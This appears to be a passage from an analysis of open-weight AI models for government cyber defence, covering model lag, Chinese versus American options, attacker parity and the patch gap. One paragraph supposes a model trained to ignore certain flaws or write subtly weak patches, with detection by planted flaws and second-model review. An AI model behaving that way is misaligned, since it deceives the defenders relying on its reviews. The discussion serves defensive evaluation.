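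According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organization that runs GLM-5.2 itself also has to control access, keep logs, monitor use and test for weaknesses, which a vendor would otherwise help with. In return, nobody else can change or withdraw the model, which is valuable to a team that has built a scaffold around it.

An installed model goes out of date quickly. Between June and November 2026, the strongest open-weight model for cyber work was probably GLM-5.2, then Kimi K3, then GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A project that replaced its model each time would have had to vet three new models in five months. Most projects would probably skip some and accept a longer lag.

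### Chinese models and American alternatives

The open-weight models that did best in the British and American government tests are all Chinese. Aspen Digital counted six Chinese models among the seven best open ones in early July, and mentioned concerns about supply chains, censorship and counterintelligence.

Running a model on an isolated network removes the most obvious danger, which is that it could send code to China. But the developer could still have trained the model to behave badly, for example by ignoring a particular kind of flaw or writing patches with a subtle weakness. This risk is theoretical, but it is hard to rule out because a model trained to ignore a flaw looks just like one that failed to detect it.

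A project can reduce the risk of a model hiding flaws by planting some in a copy of its code and checking which ones the model reports, although this test would miss any trigger that nobody thought to include. It can also have a second model from another country review the same code. Fuzzing would still find some of the flaws that a model left out.

A government project may not be allowed to take the risk. The Energy Department already bans DeepSeek's models, and the Trump administration was considering rules for open models in August, according to Axios. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios about this. If they are right, the government has another reason to keep the model off its networks.

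The American alternatives are weaker or less well tested.

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best in Fort's tests of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. It is small enough for four processors, but a model of this size is unlikely to match Kimi K3.1 Pro on long tasks.
- Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models in early December, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka compared general ability, so his figures don't show how well Ergo finds vulnerabilities.
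- Cisco released Antares, a family of small models for searching code for flaws, in late July. It offers them to verified defenders.

By the same formula, a lag of 177 days corresponds to a factor of about 3.1 in task length, compared with 1.8 for 93 days. A project that refuses Chinese models would therefore lose a further factor of about 1.7, if Raschka's general figures apply to security work. That loss matters, but many government projects would accept it to avoid a model they can't trust.

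American companies have also released free scaffolds, so a project doesn't have to build everything itself. Aspen Digital lists Capital One's VulnHunter, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to look for flaws in source code, and a Cisco specification for building a scaffold, though neither includes a model.

### Does a defender need to match the best attacker?

A defender doesn't necessarily need a model as good as the attacker's, because the defender can search first. A state project has its own source code, test suites and design documents, while an outsider usually has none of these. If the project finds and repairs a flaw before anyone attacks, it no longer matters how good the attacker's model is at finding it.

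A cheaper model can also search more often. Fort compares this to sending a thousand adequate detectives to look everywhere instead of one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. If a model has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw each time it reads the code, and the readings are independent, it has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of finding the flaw in 20 readings. But more readings won't help if the model can't understand the flaw at all. Qwen3 32B, for example, classified the flawed OpenBSD code as secure, and a model that can't recognize the flaw would probably repeat that mistake.

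The flaws that remain after such a search are harder to find, but an attacker with a stronger model needs only one of them. Suppose the project's model can find 40 flaws in a program, and the attacker's model can find those 40 plus another 20. If the project repairs all 40, the attacker can still find the other 20. The repairs make an attack harder but don't keep the attacker out, so the project still needs isolation, access controls and people who watch for intruders.

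In practice, two models' findings overlap only partly. AISLE says it found flaws in OpenSSL, curl and FreeBSD after Mythos had scanned the code. If so, even a frontier model misses flaws that a different system can find, and a project might gain more from using several models than from using the best one alone.

How much parity matters also depends on the attacker. Many criminals will use the same open-weight models, since these are cheap and have few safeguards. The security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source agents against Taiwan's government. A project with the same model is at no disadvantage against such attackers. A foreign intelligence agency may have stronger models of its own, and would be more interested than most criminals in a state AI project.

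Relying on open-weight models gives a defender less time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare, before anyone can download a model with similar skills and remove its safeguards. A project that has only open-weight models gets no such period, because it receives each new model on the same day as attackers. It would have to scan its code and fix any flaws it found immediately, while an attacker could start using the model without vetting it first. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but a US government project is unlikely to be among them.

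Speed matters even more for software that the project didn't write. Mozilla publishes the corrected source code for Firefox before users receive the update, so anyone can study the correction and work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A better model wouldn't help the defender much here, because Mozilla has already found and fixed the flaw. The project has to install the update before someone uses the attack, and installing it takes longer on an isolated network.
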